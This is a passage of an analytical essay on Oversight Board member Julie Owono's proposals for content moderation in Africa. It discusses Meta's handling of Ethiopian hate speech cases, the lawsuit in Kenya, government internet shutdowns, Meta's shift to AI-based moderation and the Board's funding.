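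The two Amharic-speaking reviewers reached the outcome that the Board later approved, though under another rule, so Meta's failure here wasn't simply a lack of people who could read the language. Meta overruled them after a closer look, with help from its regional team. In that team's translation, the user accused Tigrayan teachers, health workers and merchants of guiding the fighters. An outside translator read the teachers, health workers and merchants as the residents who had supplied the story. In both versions the user accused Tigrayan civilians of helping the TPLF, so it is hard to see how Meta concluded that the post didn't target them.

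The company lacked a sound way to judge an accusation against civilians in the middle of a war. It had put Ethiopia in its highest risk category, but told the Board that this had no effect on how it judged the post. It had also set up special operations centres for Ethiopia in June and September 2021, and closed each within the month. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms failed to adequately moderate genocidal content during Tigray war* summarises a later study by researchers including former moderators and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. They also think that language skills are not enough, and they faulted platforms for neglecting dialects, cultural practices and social context. Knowledge of these is close to what Owono means by local knowledge.

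One weakness of the Board's ruling is that almost no report from an area under a communications blackout can be verified, even if it is true. The user said he was protecting his community, and the Board accepted that accurate reports of atrocities can save lives, but said he could have given some supporting detail without exposing his sources. A strict rule against unverified claims would also silence some of the online reports from closed-off parts of Cameroon that Owono values. The Board doesn't name the five members who prepare each decision, and a majority of the whole Board approves it, so there is no way to tell how Owono voted on Raya Kobo.

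The Board also made three recommendations to Meta. The first two were to recognise in its statement of values that online speech can endanger lives, and to state in its community standards that unverified rumours are more dangerous in war. The third was for an independent assessment of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hatred in Ethiopia, including whether Meta's language coverage was good enough. The Board wanted Meta to publish the assessment in full within six months of responding to the Board. In January 2022 Meta said it would look into whether this was feasible. Crisis Group reports that Meta later said it had already done an internal review, which it couldn't publish for safety and privacy reasons. Without an independent assessment, outsiders still have to rely on leaks, small tests and single cases.

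### A call for arson that stayed up

On 6 April 2023, during protests in Amhara, a Facebook user called for people to burn down a hotel that he said belonged to an army general. He included the general's name, the address and a photograph. Another user reported the post, but Meta left it up and removed it only after the Oversight Board raised the case, according to the Board's *Hotel in Ethiopia*.

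This was a plain case of under-removal. A reviewer needed no special knowledge of Ethiopian politics to see that the post called for arson. By then, Meta had been able to strengthen its work in Ethiopia for more than two years. The Board didn't say what language the post was in or whether a person or software had handled the report, so it is unclear what went wrong.

### The lawsuit in Kenya

In October 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Amhara, as a Tigrayan and linked him to the TPLF. The posts included his name, photograph and workplace, and his son, Abrham Meareg, reported them repeatedly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed the professor home and shot him dead.

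Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research group, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. Tekle says false posts calling him a TPLF agent have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. The three want Meta to stop recommending harmful posts, moderate equally well across languages, and pay into a fund for victims. Reports put the fund at either $1.6 billion or $2.4 billion.

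Meta argued that it isn't registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service send such disputes to American courts. In April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi refused to dismiss the case over these objections. He reasoned that Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over violations by moderators who work in Kenya, the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM reported. He also sent the case to a bench of several judges because it raised new and complex questions, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026, Gathimba reported the day before. No court has yet ruled on whether Meta bears any blame for the professor's death.

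Owono argues that companies take less care where they face less legal risk, and the ruling on jurisdiction shows that an African court can create legal risk for them. But the court could rule this way because Meta's contractor had moderators in Nairobi. A company that wants to avoid African courts might therefore keep its moderators out of Africa, which would make it harder to hire people who know the region.

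### Does hate speech online cause violence offline?

In August 2021 a Facebook user accused the Qimant, a minority in Amhara, of helping the opposition forces, and named a town where they lived. Two days later, killers dragged 12 residents from their homes and murdered them, according to Legalbrief's *Facebook aware of inflammatory Ethiopian posts* (2021). The post may have prompted the killings, but the user had also written that "the punishment has been imposed" and that "the clean-up continues", so he may have been cheering on attacks that were already under way.

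Because of cases like this, Stremlau (2022), in *Online speech and offline violence*, doubts that the link is as simple as campaigners suggest. She studies media and conflict at Oxford, and accepts that platforms moderate African content badly. But when she and her colleagues reviewed ten years of research on the subject, only about a dozen of more than 25,000 texts met their criteria. Most of the researchers assumed that technology has great influence in Africa, and Stremlau's team found very little evidence of how it leads to violence.

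Stremlau compares the debate with the one over Rwanda, where many people blame the radio station Mille Collines for the 1994 genocide. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed dozens of people involved in the violence and compared when broadcasts and attacks occurred. He found that radio could not explain how most of the violence started or why most of the killers took part, though it did spur on a small number of people and reinforce what others were hearing elsewhere. The Oversight Board's Raya Kobo decision, however, cited the genocide as proof that repeated hateful messages can together become a cause of violence.

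Ethiopia gives some support to Stremlau's caution. Most Ethiopians were not online in 2020, the government had cut off Tigray for months, and the war grew out of a struggle between armed political leaders. Officials also spread hatred through speeches, and ACCORD's *The Interaction of Mass Media and Social Media in Fuelling Ethnic Violence* argues that traditional and social media stoked the violence together. It would be very hard to isolate Facebook's share. Still, a review that finds few good studies mainly shows how little researchers know, not that the posts were harmless.

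The claim is easier to believe about one victim than about a whole war. Facebook could have helped a few men choose Meareg Amare as their victim even if it had almost no effect on whether the war happened. To prove this, his son's lawyers would need evidence that the killers saw the posts or heard about them from someone who had. Moderators can't wait for that kind of evidence. In Raya Kobo, the Board asked only whether the post raised the risk of violence. That is a sensible test for removing a post, but judges may want more than a raised risk before they make Meta pay for a death.

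## What does Owono want changed, and what stands in the way?

Owono wants platforms to hire more moderators, but extra staff would not be enough without better guidance. The Oversight Board's report on its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, describes a video of men in Nigeria who were beaten for allegedly being gay. The Board overruled three moderators who had reviewed the video and left it up, even though it showed the men's faces in a country that criminalises same-sex relationships.

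Most of Owono's proposals are about how companies make and explain their rules. She complained to the Technology Policy Institute in 2022 that platforms change their rules "scandal by scandal" and that moderators often lack clear guidance. She wants users to know the rules in advance, how often a platform enforced each one in a given year, and whether a person or a machine did it. Publishing these enforcement figures is one of her most practical ideas, and splitting them by language would make them more useful. If Meta published its error rates for Hausa and English, outsiders could test her claim about unequal moderation without waiting for another leak.

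She also wants companies to advertise their rules in newspapers and "do a tour around the world" to explain them. That would cost little, but if people ignore the report button because they expect nothing to happen, advertisements won't change their minds until reports start getting results.

Owono also wants engineers to think about safety before they launch a product. She compared this with cybersecurity, where she said a new product needs authorisation. She didn't say who would authorise a social network, and a government with that power could use it to keep out a platform it disliked.

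In 2023, Owono gave Wonks and War Rooms five lessons from the Board, starting with independent oversight. She said every platform needs a separate body, free from "commercial and PR interests", to assess its moderation. Another lesson was partnership, since neither companies nor governments can solve the problem alone.

### The talks in Cameroon

Owono's main example of partnership comes from Cameroon, where she was born and grew up. She told the Technology Policy Institute that the government had cut off the internet completely and later blocked only social media, supposedly to fight fake news and hate speech. The complete cut began in January 2017 and lasted about three months, but it covered only the two English-speaking regions. Owono thought officials were frustrated because Facebook and Twitter left up posts the government considered harmful.

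In 2018 her organisation invited the government, the platforms and local civil society groups to talk. It also invited American and European Union diplomats, and the telecom companies, which carry out any block of social media or the internet. Owono urged the platforms to explain their rules, and the local groups described the fake news and hate speech they were seeing. By her account, the talks reassured the government, which decided against a block. The platforms then did a lot to explain their rules and reporting tools to users. "There hasn't been any incident ever since," she said in June 2022.

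That last claim is doubtful. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet outages, reported restrictions on Facebook and WhatsApp in Cameroon in October 2018, on the eve of the presidential election results. Owono didn't give the month of the talks, so the restrictions may have come first. OONI's short profile of her doesn't mention the talks.

Even if the blocking did stop afterwards, the talks may not have been the reason. Shutdowns are expensive, and Owono herself cited a Brookings Institution estimate that they cost over $2 billion worldwide in 2016. She also doesn't say that the platforms hired more reviewers for Cameroon or removed more hate speech after the talks. At best, the example shows that talks can persuade a government to keep the internet on.

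### Why she doesn't simply ask for more removal

Owono worries that governments turn companies into "agents of censorship". She said India adopted a law against fake news and then used it to make platforms take down criticism of the government's handling of the pandemic. Turkey required foreign platforms to keep a representative in the country, which she considers dangerous for the representative, who will sometimes have to refuse the government's demands. The same danger complicates her call for local knowledge, since a company that hires people in a repressive country gives the government someone to threaten.

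She therefore wants any limit on speech to be clear, necessary and proportionate, the test the Board takes from the United Nations covenant. A moderator applying this test would ask whether a milder step than deletion, such as a warning screen, could prevent the harm.

The Board's five-year report gives an example of what can go wrong without such a test. Meta used to remove posts that put the Arabic word *shaheed*, roughly "martyr", near the name of a person or group it considered dangerous. Meta wrongly assumed that the word was always praise, and the word led to more removals worldwide than any other. After Meta carried out most of the Board's proposals for relaxing the rule, the Board counted 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among posts with over 50,000 views. The count doesn't show how many of the extra posts were harmless. Still, a platform that deleted more posts in languages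 its staff understood poorly would probably make this kind of mistake more often.

If a government refuses to negotiate, Owono wants companies to tell users which posts the government has ordered blocked and to teach people how to get around censorship. She compares this with the public health messages that platforms showed during the pandemic. The policy would be risky for a company with local staff or advertisers to protect.

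### The risk of working with governments

*Inequalities and Content Moderation*, by Giovanni De Gregorio and Nicole Stremlau, warns that closer ties between platforms and governments can serve repression. An interviewer at the Technology Policy Institute asked Owono how often negotiation works when a government is actively silencing people. She admitted the room for it was shrinking. But she thinks many governments are "really lost" because they used to control a handful of news outlets and now face thousands of sources. She called this view "probably naive", then took back the word "naive".

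Owono's hope that better moderation will prevent censorship looks a little naive in the case of Nigeria, which blocked Twitter for several months in 2021. She put this down mainly to "a misunderstanding" and said that the government restored access after talking to the company. But the block came days after Twitter had deleted a threatening post by President Muhammadu Buhari. Nigeria was punishing Twitter for enforcing its rules against a powerful politician, so better moderation can also provoke censorship.

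As a safeguard, she wants to bring in civil society groups and outside experts, and she opposes private deals. She made a similar demand about Facebook's African internet cable, telling the Center for Humane Technology that communities needed "a seat at the table". The safeguard works only if the government doesn't choose which groups attend and the groups can speak without fear of arrest.

A rule that makes companies disclose government requests is harder to get around. After a Board case about a post on Abdullah Öcalan, the jailed Kurdish leader, Meta began telling users when it removes their posts at a government's request. It also names the government body that made the request, unless the law forbids it.

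### Whose human rights?

Some legal scholars, who call their approach Third World approaches to international law, argue that colonial powers shaped much of that law and that presenting it as universal can hide whose interests it serves. Their criticism matters for Owono's position because she wants more local knowledge in moderation, yet relies on a global framework to decide what people may say.

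Owono told Wonks and War Rooms that virtually all members of the United Nations have agreed to respect the covenant. This is a fair answer to the charge that the framework is foreign, but she accuses many of those same governments of censorship. Her answer also doesn't settle who decides what is "necessary" in a town in Amhara. The covenant was written for governments, and the Board admits that applying it to a company takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination".

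For most users, the practical alternatives to this framework are the rules Meta writes in California or whatever their own government allows, and neither gives an Ethiopian or a Cameroonian much more say.

### Would it cost too much?

Africa has some 2,000 languages, and many of its markets earn platforms little money. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body, has nevertheless called for moderation to cover African languages in full. If that means trained reviewers and a good classifier for every language, it would be extremely expensive, and some languages have very few speakers online. Owono asks only for more investment, and cost is a much weaker objection to that, particularly for languages like Swahili and Hausa, which have tens of millions of speakers. A company could start with the languages that have the most users and the places most at risk of violence.

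Meta now suggests that AI has largely solved the problem, but its March announcement didn't list the languages its newer systems cover or give an accuracy figure for any of them (Meta, 2026). It said the systems work in the languages "spoken by 98% of people online", up from about 80 languages before. Someone who speaks both Wolof and French might count towards the 98% because of her French, even if she posts in Wolof. Most of the successes Meta reported were against scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) also says that the systems understand regional code words and slang, but its example is a fake website for a sporting goods shop.

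Meta also plans to rely less on outside contractors like the one that employed its reviewers in Nairobi. According to a June 2026 Financial Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, large language models had already taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta wanted to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta said the models made 13% fewer errors than people in its tests and caught 10% more violations. One insider said the models still removed harmless posts and the rollout had too little oversight.

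An overall improvement can hide a decline in a small language. If 1% of human reviewers' errors were in Somali, the models could make twice as many errors in Somali and still make 13% fewer overall, as long as they made about 14% fewer in the other languages. The models also learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so if a Kenyan reviewer guessed wrong about Tanzanian Swahili, a model could learn the same mistake.

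APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that users in the Global South will suffer most from the change. It notes that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, including people who worked on platform safety. The warning is mainly a prediction, and good models could well do better than exhausted reviewers who have 25 seconds per post. The Financial Times reported that the shift should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason, but with those savings it could easily pay native speakers to check the models in the more widely spoken African languages.

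### What Meta has changed since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate speech rules and announced a new approach to fact-checking. It has also focused its own searches for harmful posts on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. Meta says this has reduced mistakes, and Owono has good reason to welcome fewer wrongful removals.

The change could still be unfair to the users she worries about. If Meta looks for fewer kinds of harmful posts itself, it depends more on users to report the rest, and it will miss more of them where people seldom report posts.

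Meta is also testing Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate, in 16 Latin American countries. It may use them to replace professional fact-checkers there, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Board warned in September 2026 that the notes were not an adequate substitute and urged Meta to keep both. A language with few users may not have enough volunteers to write and rate the notes.

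### Can the Oversight Board make Meta spend more?

In her interview on the Oversight Board website, Owono rejected the idea that the Board is "a PR exercise", saying that its rulings bind Meta, that Meta has complied, and that policies have changed as a result. Even if all of this is true, it does not give the Board any power over Meta's budget.

Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, from December 2025, reports that the Board published just over 200 decisions in five years. Some took most of a year, even when the post had credibly incited violence. Carozza, the Board's co-chair, told Platformer that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mean much by themselves. He thinks they matter when the Board connects them to wider problems.

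The Board did manage this in a case about a shared Al Jazeera post. It recommended an outside review of whether Meta's moderation of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was biased. Meta commissioned one, and the reviewers found that its moderation in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression. Much of the bias came from poor guidance for moderators and a lack of language resources, which also led Meta to leave up antisemitic posts. In 2022 Meta said it would hire more moderators who could review the relevant dialects.

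Owono wants this kind of result, but it came from a recommendation that Meta was free to reject. When the Board asked for an independent assessment of Ethiopia, Meta offered only an internal review that it wouldn't publish.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation, reluctantly gave it a C. She told Platformer that outside groups used to have to know someone at Facebook, and that the Board gives them an open way to be heard. But she also thinks members hold back because they don't want to lose a good salary. Owono is a Board member, which is a reason to treat her defence of it with some caution.

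The Board's response to the January 2025 changes supports Klonick's criticism. Meta hadn't warned the Board, which nonetheless said it welcomed the new approach to fact-checking. Carozza conceded that acting like a court had made the Board too reluctant to speak out. The Board has since become more vocal, and in October 2026 it published a statement from its co-chairs about Meta's handling of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

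Meta funds the Board through a trust and can't take back money it has already committed, but it decides how much to add. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that by early April 2026, Meta had told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut the funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. It was also referring fewer cases to the Board.

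On 28 May 2026 the Board announced that Meta had promised enough extra money to keep it running through 2028. Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would also keep referring difficult cases and responding to recommendations. Neither side disclosed the amount. The promise does not cover the years after 2028, the date in Platformer's report. One option under discussion that spring was for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms, but no other platform had hired the Board in its first five years.
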